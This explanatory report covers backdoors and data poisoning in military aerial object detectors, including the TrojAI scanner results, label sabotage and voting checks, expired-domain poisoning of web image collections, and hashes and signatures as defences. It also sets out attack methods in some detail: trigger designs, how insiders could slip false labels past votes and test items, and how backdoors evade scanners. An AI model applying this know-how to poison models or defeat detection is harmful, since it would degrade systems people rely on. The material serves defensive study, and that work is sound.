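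Adding correctly labelled pictures of the trigger to the training data may achieve very little. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tried to make a face classifier mistake one person for another when the first wore sunglasses. As a baseline, they added genuine, correctly labelled photographs of the second person wearing sunglasses. In four of five pairs this never worked, even when the added photographs made up 10% of the second person's pictures. In the fifth pair it worked 82% of the time, but that classifier made the mistake 26% of the time without the added photographs, possibly because the second person wore similar eyeglasses.

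This counts against disguising trucks with a mark that the enemy has learned to associate with civilian cars. The face classifier could already recognise the second person without the sunglasses, so it gained little by relying on them. A detector that can already recognise a car would likewise gain little by relying on a mark on the car's roof. The evidence is modest, because it comes from a classifier and clear photographs of ten people. In a blurred drone frame, where cars and small trucks look much alike, a bold mark might be the best clue available.

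Dao and colleagues did much better when they edited the pixels of correctly labelled photographs, reaching 98% to 100% on faces with their strongest method. The same method reached at most 36% when the trigger was a tennis ball beside a cat. It also requires access to the image files, which a crew that can only paint its equipment does not have.

An opponent could avoid an army's annotators by planting the backdoor in a pretrained model. Ma and colleagues further trained a CenterNet model that missed the wearer of the shirt 99% of the time, using clean images and adding two new classes. It still missed the wearer 79% of the time. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their models on 50 or 100 clean pictures of traffic signs, and in most cases the vanishing attack still worked more than 40% of the time. In both experiments, however, the new pictures were much like the old ones. An army would retrain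 on many thousands of drone frames, showing different objects from a different viewpoint, and neither experiment shows how much of a backdoor would survive that.

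## Hidden triggers in satellite and aerial images

A trigger for an aerial detector has to work in images where a truck may be only a few dozen pixels long. Researchers had planted backdoors in models for overhead imagery by 2022, and TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, later planted them in aerial detectors. Its evaluators trained hundreds of detectors, some poisoned and some clean, and challenged other teams to tell them apart.

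### Early attacks on satellite-image classifiers

The first studies attacked classifiers rather than detectors. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a survey, credits Brewer and colleagues with the first backdoors in models that classify satellite images. They used UC Merced, a public collection of 2,100 overhead pictures in 21 land-use classes such as runway, harbour and car park, and a set of road pictures graded by road quality. From the results on both datasets, the survey concludes that backdoors can seriously threaten such classifiers.

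Each pixel in a UC Merced image covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a trigger 10 pixels wide would be 3 metres across, the size of a large tarpaulin. An opponent could lay a tarpaulin beside a runway but would gain little, because an analyst who sees a runway labelled "harbour" will notice the mistake at once. A detector that leaves one aircraft out of its list with no sign of an error is more dangerous.

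A visible patch can also reveal the attack to anyone who reviews the training images. Dräger and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022). A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and fine detail. They mixed a faint copy of a second image, the trigger, into the coarse version, then recombined the result with the original detail.

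In the simplest case, two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 100 and 110 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their average is 105, and each differs from it by 5. If the same spot in the trigger picture has an average of 145 and the attacker mixes in 10% of it, the new average is 0.9 × 105 + 0.1 × 145 = 109. Restoring the difference of 5 gives pixels of 104 and 114. A reviewer won't notice a change of 4, but a model can learn the faint pattern if it is repeated across many training images.

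The attacker then has to make the same change to every image in which the backdoor should work, which can't be done with paint. The method is therefore useful only to someone who can edit images between the satellite and the model, and that person could erase the aircraft instead.

### TrojAI's aerial round

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme was meant for buyers who receive a finished model, cannot see how the supplier trained it, and want to know whether it contains a backdoor.

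The evaluators trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors, on tasks ranging from reading traffic signs to spotting malware. In each round they released some of the models and disclosed which ones had backdoors. Competing teams used these to build scanners, programs that examine a model and estimate the chance that it has a backdoor. NIST then ran the scanners on its own servers against models the teams had never seen.

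Round 13, in February 2023, included aerial images. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* lists 128 detectors for the teams to practise on, 192 for the test and 192 in reserve, though the final report gives slightly fewer. The evaluators trained some detectors on synthetic street scenes, with invented traffic signs pasted onto backgrounds from real streets and a video game. They trained others on DOTA_v2, a public collection of aerial images with boxes around aircraft, ships, vehicles and other objects. The round covered three detector designs, but the evaluators could not get one of them, DETR, to train reliably and built no DETR models for the aerial images.

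The backdoors had four kinds of effect. If the trigger were a red X beside a parked aircraft, it could make the detector label the aircraft as a ship, omit it, shift its box by one box-length in a chosen direction, or report the X itself as an object. Some triggers affected a single object, while others affected every object of a class in the image, so that one X could hide every bomber at an airfield.

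The evaluators made many triggers conditional. The X might work only in red, only with a certain texture or only on a certain part of the object. They also added inactive triggers, such as an X of the wrong colour, to some images, including images for clean detectors. A scanner therefore could not succeed just by identifying which detectors had seen odd shapes during training. In one example from the final report, the trigger sits in a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

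### How well the scanners did

The table gives each method's AUROC for the round, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect scanner.

| Method | What it examines | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion (ODSCAN) | Patches that make the detector fail | 0.93 |
| Misclassification statistics | Which classes the detector confuses when test patches are present | 0.76 |
| Weight statistics | Summary figures for the detector's internal numbers | 0.75 |
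| Linear weight analysis | The internal numbers themselves | 0.51–0.56 |

The test included fewer than 200 detectors, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.75 is too small to be meaningful, but ODSCAN's lead is too large to be chance. The scores pool street and aerial detectors, so they do not show whether backdoors are easier or harder to find in aerial detectors than in street detectors, although NIST designed the round partly to learn how well scanners work on different kinds of images.

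In an earlier round, which used two detector designs trained only on the everyday photographs in COCO, linear weight analysis scored between 0.90 and 0.96, about as well as ODSCAN. When the evaluators later varied the dataset and the detector design, linear weight analysis did little better than chance, while ODSCAN's score barely changed.

As with AutoDetect, most of ODSCAN's warnings would be false if backdoors were rare. ODSCAN correctly classified 94% of 594 detectors from the two rounds, about half of which had backdoors. If it errs equally often on clean and poisoned detectors, and one in 100 detectors that an army buys is poisoned, only about one warning in seven would be right. However, NIST allowed ten minutes per detector, while an army about to put a detector on thousands of drones could spend a week checking it.

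### Weight analysis

In weight analysis, the scanner searches the detector's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, for traces of a backdoor without running the detector on any images.

A team from the University of California San Diego gives the clearest explanation of why a backdoor might leave traces in a model. Suppose a backdoor makes a model output "truck" whenever the trigger appears, whatever else is in the picture. A far wider range of image features must then count towards "truck" than towards any other class. The last layer has a separate row of weights for each class, and the "truck" row tends to gain extra positive weights.

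Say the rows for five classes add up to 9, 10, 10, 11 and 19. A standard test for a single outlier divides the gap between the odd value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

Q = (19 − 11) / (19 − 9) = 0.8

For five values, anything above about 0.71 counts as an outlier at the usual 95% level, so the "truck" class deserves a closer look. A backdoor that turns only buses into trucks would leave a weaker trace, because less extra evidence would count toward the "truck" class.

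Most teams did not rely on one such sign. The weight-statistics scanner in the table works in three steps:

1. It calculates figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread for each layer of every practice detector.
2. It trains a simple classifier on those figures, using the evaluators' answers, to separate poisoned detectors from clean ones.
3. It calculates the same figures for an unknown detector and lets the classifier judge them.

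Linear weight analysis skips the summary figures and trains on the weights themselves, after picking out those that best separate the two groups.

The method's main weakness is its second step, which needs many similar detectors, each known to be clean or poisoned. TrojAI's teams received these from the evaluators. An army that has bought a single detector would have to train dozens of its own, poison half of them, and hope that the enemy had used a similar attack.

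Reese and colleagues report that weight-based backdoor scanners did worse on larger models when the data and type of trigger were held constant. A backdoor has to change some weights a great deal in a small model that needs all its capacity for its task, but in a large model with an easy task, the change can be spread thinly over many weights. Many military detectors probably fall into the second group, because developers take a large pretrained model and train it to recognize a short list of vehicles.

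Finally, the result is only a probability, so a buyer who confronts a supplier with a score of 0.8 cannot show the trigger or demonstrate the fault.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the failure to the pattern that causes it. *BEAGLE* (2023), a paper on backdoor forensics, describes the basic procedure for classifiers. The scanner needs the model and a few clean images. It picks a false class, such as "ship", and searches for one change to the images that makes the model assign them all to that class.

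The search starts with a random patch. The scanner calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's confidence in "ship", changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. Some patch will always succeed if it is big enough, because a large picture of a ship will make any honest model answer "ship". The scanner therefore also penalises size:

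cost = failure to produce the false class + σ × size of the patch

The method gradually increases σ, the penalty per pixel, which forces the patch to shrink. If σ is 0.001, a patch of 2,000 pixels has a penalty of 2, and a patch of 100 pixels has a penalty of 0.1. A patch that still works when it is tiny suggests that someone trained the model to respond to it.

This search takes much longer for detectors. With 18 classes, there are 18 × 17 = 306 ways to turn one class into another. Each image also contains many objects, and the detector considers many possible boxes around each. In the earlier round, scanners made for classifiers would have needed about 50 hours per detector, 300 times the limit.

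ODSCAN, developed at Purdue, cut this to a few hundred seconds. It first uses a few clean images to choose the pairs of classes most likely to be involved. It then places a patch near an object and tries for a few steps to change every possible box around it at once. After those steps, it works only on the boxes whose confidence in the false class has risen most. It allows only patches with simple polygon shapes, which excludes faint changes spread over the whole picture. Finally, it tests whether the finished patch makes the detector fail often enough, and with enough confidence, to count as a trigger.

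Restricting the scanner to patches is sensible for a battlefield, since an army can paint a panel but can't tint the whole landscape. The scanner would still miss the wavelet trigger and anything else that changes the entire image. *BEAGLE* makes the general point that an inversion method built for one kind of trigger often fails on another. This is a problem because the defender seldom knows which kind to expect. A group at Indiana University developed GRASP, a way to train backdoors that get past scanners of this type.

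A more basic difficulty is that ODSCAN's last step can't reliably tell a poisoned detector from a clean one by how often a patch fools it. Some patches fool even clean detectors more than half the time, because no detector is perfect. The patches that ODSCAN recovers from poisoned detectors often work only 50% to 70% of the time, because it seldom reproduces the trigger exactly. ODSCAN therefore also has to compare how confident the detector is in its mistakes.

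The overlap could be worse for backdoors that an enemy plants in the field. TrojAI's evaluators built triggers that worked almost every time, but the face printed on a T-shirt was far less reliable. Reese and colleagues tested scanners on weaker backdoors only in language models. In one round, the scores hardly fell. In another, four scanners that had scored perfectly on strong backdoors varied widely on weaker ones, and the worst did no better than guessing. Nobody ran this test on detectors, but a weak backdoor in a detector could plausibly pass for an ordinary flaw.

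### Natural trojans

Models also develop hidden triggers without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a model trained to tell schools from military bases in overhead images. Most schools in the training set have a football pitch and hardly any bases do, so the model learns to treat a pitch as a sign of a school and labels a base with a pitch as a school. An enemy who discovers this could hide a base from the model by building a pitch on it, without tampering with the training data.

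This is a shortcut like the one a detector might learn from striped trucks, and the pitch acts like a backdoor trigger.

The evaluators proposed a way to measure such faults. They keep the true class fixed, compare the model's error rate with and without the suspect feature, and ask whether the difference could be chance. Suppose the model mislabels 20 of 200 bases without a pitch, or 10%, and 20 of 50 bases with one, or 40%. Over all 250 bases, the error rate is 16%. The score is the difference divided by its expected random variation:

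*S* = (0.40 − 0.10) / √[0.16 × 0.84 × (1/200 + 1/50)] ≈ 5.2

A score above about 2 is already unlikely to be chance, so the pitch is almost certainly correlated with the extra errors, but it may not cause them. Bases with pitches may be larger, or lie in countries that the training set hardly covers, and the method assumes that features aren't linked in these ways. A tester could check for a causal effect by digitally adding a pitch to pictures of the same 200 bases.

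Natural faults in clean detectors also cause scanners to raise false alarms. In the COCO round, at least half of the teams' best scanners wrongly flagged 8 of the 72 clean detectors in the test. The share of clean models flagged this way was between 4% and 14% in most of the rounds the evaluators examined. They found a few tendencies among these models, such as heavier training against evasion, but none held in every round.

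In another experiment, the evaluators searched for patches that would fool clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. In poisoned classifiers, the search sometimes found the planted trigger, and those patches worked very well. Other small patches on the signs had similar success rates in both groups, never above 80%, while planted triggers almost always worked. This is fairly good evidence that a strong planted backdoor differs from a natural fault. It is not much evidence about weak backdoors, for the same reason that ODSCAN's scores aren't.

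### Why intent is hard to prove

Suppose a scanner finds that a red X makes a detector miss aircraft. The X might be a planted trigger. The detector might also have learned it from data nobody tampered with, for example if ground crews mark unserviceable aircraft with a red X and annotators were told not to label those aircraft. Or it might be a chance weakness that no training image explains. The detector would behave the same way in all three cases. Some of the evaluators preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent.

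The Purdue team developed Ex-Ray to separate planted triggers from natural ones. It identifies the features that distinguish two classes in clean images, then checks whether the suspicious patch mostly supplies those features. If a patch makes a classifier mistake trucks for buses by adding something like a row of windows, Ex-Ray treats it as natural, because windows distinguish buses from trucks. A red X doesn't distinguish buses from trucks, so it would remain suspect. Ex-Ray made several classifier scanners more accurate, one of them by 17 to 41%.

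That helps against an attacker who chooses an arbitrary symbol. It would be much harder to accuse an attacker who chooses a football pitch, a camouflage net or a type of shelter, because an ordinary training set could have taught the model the same behaviour. An army that controls only what the other side films would leave the least evidence, since every image would be genuine and every label correct.

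Even with a record of where each training image came from, and a second detector trained without the suspect images, investigators might show only that certain images caused the fault. To prove that someone intended it, they would need evidence from outside the model, such as an order, a defector or an intercepted message.

Intent matters less to the engineer deciding whether to use the detector. A detector that misses aircraft beside a red X is unsafe whoever is responsible, and the same scanners can find the fault. But intent does affect what should happen next, because a planted backdoor suggests that the supplier or the labelling chain is compromised and that there may be other backdoors.

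### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI's second phase, from 2022, also covered repair. Throwing away a poisoned model is expensive, and a scanner's warning may be false. The evaluators scored repairs by a measure they called fidelity, which rewards removing the backdoor and penalises damage to the model's ordinary accuracy:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

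On traffic-sign classifiers, a simple repair that deleted some of the weights scored 0.52. The trigger still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell to 71%. A more elaborate method from the research institute SRI scored up to 0.97, with the trigger working 7% of the time and accuracy at 96%. SRI's method corrects the model's internal signals as it processes each image, which it learned to do from other classifiers with known backdoors. When its reference images came from a different kind of scene, the trigger worked 29% of the time.

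Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. Repairs can weaken a backdoor, but no method from the programme can guarantee that it is gone. The programme's dedicated repair rounds tested repairs only on image classifiers and language models, not on aerial detectors.

Even a 7% success rate could help an opponent who can use the trigger often. If 100 trucks with the trigger pass under a drone, a detector that the trigger still fools 7% of the time would miss about seven of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many trucks the detector would miss without the trigger.

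### Backdoors that the evaluators planted themselves

TrojAI shows that aerial detectors can contain backdoors with several kinds of effect, and that a good scanner can find most of the strong ones. It does not show that an opponent could put one into a military detector. The evaluators chose the triggers, edited the images, changed the labels and ran the training, and they could discard their failures. In the aerial round alone, they left 1,119 detectors unused, some because they were surplus and others because they missed the required accuracy. An enemy who poisons somebody else's training set gets one attempt and does not see the result.

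The evaluators inserted the triggers into image files, so the round also did not test whether a painted X would still work in haze, in shadow or when viewed at an angle.

Reese and colleagues say that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Tests of the programme's methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. These results are mildly reassuring about public models but provide almost no evidence about military detectors, which armies do not upload to public repositories. A scanner can also miss a backdoor of a type it was not built to detect.

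Screening the training data was outside TrojAI's initial scope, although some teams explored it a little. The organisers reasoned that buyers of a finished model often have no access to the data, so a tool such as AutoDetect would have nothing to check. Foreign partners who train on Ukrainian combat footage without direct access to sensitive images are in a similar position. They could run a scanner like ODSCAN on the finished detector with a few clean pictures of their own. If the scanner found a patch that hid tanks, they would still need Ukraine's help to trace the training images that made the detector respond to it.

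## Tampering with labels and public image collections

An opponent can also corrupt a training set by getting false labels past the people who check them, or by replacing pictures in the public collections that developers download. Neither method requires deceiving a camera or sending anyone near the front.

### Who labels the pictures

In October 2017 Google sent raw overhead images to CrowdFlower, a company that gives small online tasks to workers around the world. The images were for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video and other imagery. The Intercept (2019), which obtained emails about the work, reported that these workers supplied the first labels used to train Google's software to distinguish buildings, trees and other objects.

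An account executive at the company, by then renamed Figure Eight, confirmed its role in September 2018 and said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Many of the platform's users lived in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, but The Intercept did not report that anyone in Russia had labelled Maven's images. When it asked whether crowd workers were still contributing, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not answer, so there is little public information for 2018 and 2019.

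The client's anonymity gave some protection, because a worker who doesn't know who the client is has little reason to sabotage the job. It would not have stopped an intelligence service that recognised the imagery and signed up a few dozen people as workers.

Bad labels from that period could have affected detections for years. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the company's contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020. In Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, more than half of the detections were wrong, so a few extra errors from sabotage would have been very hard to notice.

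The United States now pays specialist contractors to label data. The NGA, which took over Maven in 2022, lists the awards in its *Contract Announcements*. In July 2024 it gave Scale AI, a large labelling company, a one-year, $24 million contract to label data for Maven. In September 2025 it awarded Sequoia, a $708 million labelling contract, to Enabled Intelligence, a smaller firm founded in 2020. Scale AI had also bid for Sequoia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025).

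Enabled Intelligence specialises in labelling data for classified systems. Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026) reports that the company has 150 staff in Virginia and that its annotators are trained to read overhead imagery and label about 95% of data correctly. Strangers cannot sign up to label this data, so an enemy would have to recruit or place an insider. But because the workforce is so small, each annotator handles a large share of the labels.

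Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an annotator deliberately mislabelled military images. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists labelling as one of the ways states, criminals and insiders could poison data. None of its four main cases involves a dishonest annotator or a military detector. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because a deliberately wrong label looks exactly like an honest mistake.

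### Checking labels by vote

A common check is to have several people label the same object and keep the majority's answer. Suppose 5% of annotators have agreed to mislabel every launcher as "civilian truck", the others never make mistakes, and a computer assigns the work at random.

If one person labels each launcher, 5% of the labels are wrong. If three people do, a wrong label wins only when at least two of them are dishonest. With *p* as the dishonest share, the chance of that is:

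3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.0025 × 0.95 + 0.000125 ≈ 0.007

| People labelling each launcher | Wrong labels | Wrong labels among 1,000 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1 |

The votes also help identify dishonest annotators. With three votes per launcher, a dishonest annotator is outvoted 90% of the time, when the other two are honest, and an honest annotator only 0.25% of the time, when the other two are dishonest. A firm that counts lost votes separately for each annotator and class would find the dishonest annotators within a few dozen launchers. A count over all classes could miss them because they label everything except launchers correctly.

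Voting triples the cost of labelling, though. It also does little against decoys, because honest annotators shown the same convincing dummy tend to make the same mistake.

### How the vote can fail

The calculation assumes that each vote comes from a different person who judges independently. On open crowd platforms, one person may cast several votes. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, which summarises interviews by The Verge with more than two dozen annotators, describes workers who run several accounts, hide their location and use AI models to do the labelling. If one person controls two of the three accounts that vote on a launcher, that person decides the label.

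Random assignment is just as important, but labelling projects often skip it for efficiency. Staff mainly from the NGA and the Pentagon's innovation unit built xView, a public collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) explains that each annotator labelled all the objects in one general category, such as trucks. Specialists probably make fewer honest mistakes, but one dishonest truck specialist could mislabel every truck in an image.

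A reviewer who can overrule the vote can undo its benefit. Suppose one reviewer checks each label after the vote, and 5% of reviewers are dishonest and relabel every launcher as a civilian truck, while the rest accept the majority's choice. If the vote alone gets 0.7% of launchers wrong, the share of launchers labeled wrongly after review is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.007, or about 5.7%, which is worse than having one annotator and no reviewer. The xView annotators took turns as reviewers, which teaches them to spot errors but would also give each dishonest annotator a chance to overrule colleagues. Having a second reviewer check every overturned vote would restore most of the protection.

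A model that proposes labels can mislead several honest annotators at once. Suppose it proposes the wrong class for 5% of objects, and an annotator who sees a wrong proposal accepts it 80% of the time. With one annotator, 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, of all labels would be wrong. With three annotators voting by majority, the chance that at least two accept a given wrong proposal is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 90%, so about 4.5% of all labels would be wrong. The vote makes the result slightly worse here. It helps only if each annotator rejects wrong proposals more than half the time.

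There is no public data on how often military annotators accept wrong proposals. Kraus reports that an officer who used Maven for targeting described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Labelling is calmer than targeting, but annotators also have a quota to meet.

This matters more as machines take on more of the labelling. Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, reported in August that the software company Seekr would build AI agents for Enabled Intelligence to speed up labelling and quality checks. The companies say accuracy will stay at 95%. However, if the labelling and checking agents rely on similar models, the checker may miss the labeller's mistakes. An opponent who found a paint scheme that fools one would probably fool both, and so get false labels into the data without recruiting anyone. Showing annotators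 a random sample of objects without the machine's proposed labels would reveal how often they simply agree with the machine.

### How many false labels an attacker needs

The COCO experiments showed that random errors do fairly little damage to a detector, so a dishonest annotator would do more damage by concentrating on one class. In the idealised launcher example, the detector's score for a group of identical-looking objects equals the share that annotators labelled "launcher". If 5% of 1,000 launcher pictures are mislabelled, the score is 0.95 and the detector still reports every launcher. The attacker would have to mislabel more than 500 of the pictures to bring the score below a threshold of 0.5.

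The labels for a new launcher are easier to corrupt. Suppose the training set has only 40 pictures of it, ten from each of four video clips, and nothing else in the set looks similar. Then 21 wrong labels, a majority, are enough. If the firm gives each clip to one randomly chosen annotator, the conspirators must be assigned at least three of the four clips. With conspirators making up 5% of annotators, the chance of that is about 1 in 2,000. If one specialist labels all four clips, the chance is 5%.

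An annotator could also supply pictures of a marked object without a box around it, which the T-shirt backdoors needed and a truck crew can't provide alone. The crew would paint the roof of a truck, and the annotator would leave the truck unlabelled. But if the frames went to annotators at random, 95% of the marked trucks would still get a correct box, and the detector would mostly learn that the mark belongs to a truck. The plan would work only if the same few people labelled most of the frames. Rotating work between annotators is therefore a cheap way to limit what one insider can do, even when a firm can't afford three votes per object.

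### Test items with known answers

Labelling firms also mix in pictures for which they already know the answer. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), a study of kitchen videos, describes how the labelling company Hive did this. Workers had to score at least 80% on an entry test and were then given hidden test items, usually clear-cut ones, during the job. Hive dismissed those who did badly. According to the study, this helps to catch guesswork. It can miss sabotage, because an annotator who mislabels only launchers will pass if the test items show cars and houses.

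Hidden test items can catch a saboteur if they include the classes that an enemy would most want to corrupt. Suppose an annotator labels 200 launchers, ten of which are test items. If the annotator mislabels all 200, the first test item reveals it. If the annotator mislabels a random tenth of them, the chance of getting all ten test items right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the annotator mislabels a quarter, the chance falls to about 6%. A saboteur who wants to avoid detection can therefore mislabel only a few items at a time, which does little damage to an established class.

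Good test items are hard to make. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey, notes that an expert has to label them first, that workers can recognise items that are too easy, and that items that are too hard reveal little about a worker's motives. Experts may also mislabel camouflaged launchers, so the best test items would be vehicles that a ground patrol or a captured document has identified.

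The checks on xView's labels could pass a batch even if annotators had missed every object of a rare class. For each of four batches, experts labelled six one-square-kilometre areas and compared the annotators' boxes with their own. A batch passed if at least 75% of its boxes were right and they covered at least 95% of the experts' objects. At xView's average density, six such areas hold about 4,300 objects, most of them buildings and small cars. If 20 were trucks of one rare type and the annotators had missed them all, the share of objects found would drop by only half a percentage point. The batch would fail if the experts scored that truck type separately.

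### Poisoning a web collection for $60

Large public image collections are often lists of web addresses rather than pictures. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. Users have to download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was published. By then, some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put other pictures at the same addresses.

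In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of buying expired domains that host a dataset's images. They looked up every domain in ten collections and ranked the expired ones that were for sale by price per image. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The joint guidance's $60 figure comes from this kind of estimate, so it is the cost of controlling a share of a dataset, not the price of a single domain.

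An attacker can't edit the captions but can still create false labels by looking for expired addresses with the caption "car" and putting pictures of tanks there.

The researchers bought several expired domains from each collection and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded the collections. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no pictures from these domains, so they poisoned nobody's data.

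In a test on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, made a newly trained image-and-text model misclassify one chosen picture in 60% of attempts. An attacker therefore has to change very little, but must choose the picture in advance, and an army can't know which frame an enemy drone will record next month. A backdoor that works on any picture containing its trigger would be more useful on a battlefield, but the experiment didn't test one, and it didn't test a detector either.

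Carlini and colleagues also checked whether somebody had already tried this by searching CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures, for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found only one among the domains hosting more than ten pictures, and it belonged to a speculator and returned advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a sample of the domains with changed pictures. Hershkovitz counts "Wikipedia and LAION attacks" among prominent real-world cases of poisoning. That is a misleading description of this study, because the researchers altered neither Wikipedia nor LAION.

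### Are overhead collections exposed?

How an attacker could tamper with a public image collection depends on how its makers obtained the pictures. The xView images came from a commercial satellite operator, and annotators labelled them at a single facility. An attacker would need access to the operator, the facility or the server that distributes the files, and could not change the images by buying a web domain.

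Other overhead collections consist partly of pictures that researchers selected from the big web collections. *GAIA* (Zavras, Michail and colleagues, 2025) describes several. LAION-RS has 726,000 images from the English part of LAION's largest collection. RS5M has 5 million image-and-text pairs, of which more than 3 million came from 11 public collections, including LAION-400M, CC3M and a similar set called COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues found that those three web collections were open to the domain attack.

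If such a collection gives its users web addresses, it has the same weakness as its source. If it distributes the image files, no more poison can enter this way after its makers download them, but any poisoned files they downloaded stay in the collection permanently.

An attacker who controlled a random 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-RS would have about 73 images. One who searched for expired domains that had hosted a lot of aerial photographs might get many more, though nobody seems to have measured how many such domains are for sale.

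These collections pair pictures with captions, not with the boxes drawn around objects that a detector learns from, so poisoned data would probably reach a military detector through a pretrained model. A backdoor would then have to survive the army's own training of that model. There is no public evidence that a backdoor has done this in a military detector, and no public list of which pretrained models armies use.

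### Fabricated satellite images

Fabricated satellite images circulated online during the wars of 2025 and 2026. Nobody has publicly traced one into a training set. Their makers presumably wanted to persuade people that a strike had succeeded or failed, so any effect on a model would have been accidental.

Such a convincing fake could easily get into a filtered web collection, because the filters select images only by how they look. *SkyScript* (2023), which introduced LAION-RS, describes training a simple classifier on 2,000 overhead images and 50,000 others, then running it over 2.3 billion web pictures. *From LAION-5B to LAION-EO* (2023) describes building another set, LAION-EO, by starting with genuine satellite images and searching for web pictures that resembled them.

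The SkyScript filter was 99.96% accurate on a test set of about 5,200 images, which means it made two mistakes. If one of them was mistaking an ordinary photograph for an overhead image, the same error rate across 2.3 billion pictures would let in about 460,000 wrong ones, equal to well over half of the final collection. The true rate may be much lower, but the test was too small to show that.

A few fakes among hundreds of thousands of pictures would probably have no measurable effect. News accounts may copy one fake thousands of times, but duplicates were removed from RS5M. Such fakes are also poorly suited to sabotage, because a model learns little about trucks from a picture of a burning airfield. The danger would be greater if an army collected pictures of a rare enemy weapon from social media, because a dozen fakes could make up a large part of that class.

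### File hashes and digital signatures

After their study, Carlini and colleagues asked the makers of all ten collections to publish a hash of every picture. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. A developer who downloads a picture can calculate its hash and discard the picture if the hash doesn't match the published one. With a sound hash method such as SHA-256, an attacker has no practical way to make a different picture with the same hash.

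Six of the collections, including LAION-400M and CC3M, now include such hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program used for about three quarters of the downloads they had logged. But three large collections released in 2023, after the paper's first version, did not include hashes.

Strict checking also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize and compress their images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A developer who insisted on a match would lose 62% of the surviving pictures to stop an attack that nobody has yet seen, so many will be tempted to switch the check off. Looser hashes tolerate resizing, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match them.

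An army that stores its own footage can hash each frame when the drone lands and check the frames against those hashes before every round of training, since nobody has a good reason to resize the originals in between. It can also hash the labels after their final review to detect later changes.

A hash alone doesn't show who made a file, and an intruder who can replace both the picture and the list of hashes will go unnoticed. A digital signature solves both problems. The drone unit or satellite operator uses a secret key to produce a code for each file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. To replace a picture unnoticed, the intruder would also have to steal the secret key. A fabricated satellite image would fail the check or, more likely, have no signature, and developers could refuse unsigned pictures.

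The 2025 joint guidance recommends hashes, digital signatures, and records of where data came from and who has changed it. Hershkovitz, whose research had support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry, wants agencies to require such controls when they create a dataset instead of waiting until they deploy a model. Hershkovitz also advises them to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to plan how they would work with a system they no longer trust.

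Digital signatures can prove that a certain drone recorded a picture and that a certain annotator labelled it, but a signed photograph of a plywood launcher with the signed label "launcher" passes every check. The signed records become more useful once somebody suspects a fault. If an annotator turns out to be an enemy agent, the army can find every label that person produced and have others redo them. Without such records, it might have to discard the whole set.

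### Retraining on trusted images

An army that suspects its pretrained model was poisoned can train it further on images it trusts. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested this on three types of classifier. They treated 76% of their images as a public collection that an attacker had tampered with and 19% as the developer's own clean set. In the public collection, they put a trigger on about 2% of the images and gave those images the attacker's label. They trained each classifier on the public collection, then retrained it on the clean set.

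The attack on a common classifier succeeded 75% of the time before retraining and 8% afterwards, in a test that used photographs of flowers and a black square as the trigger. On another design, the success rate fell from 65% to 18%. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. An unpoisoned classifier with similar accuracy would also give the attacker's label by mistake about 3% of the time if its errors were spread evenly over the four wrong flowers. By that measure, the backdoor had almost disappeared from the first classifier but was weaker and still clearly present in the second. Retraining also sometimes failed when the trigger was a strong pattern spread over the whole image.

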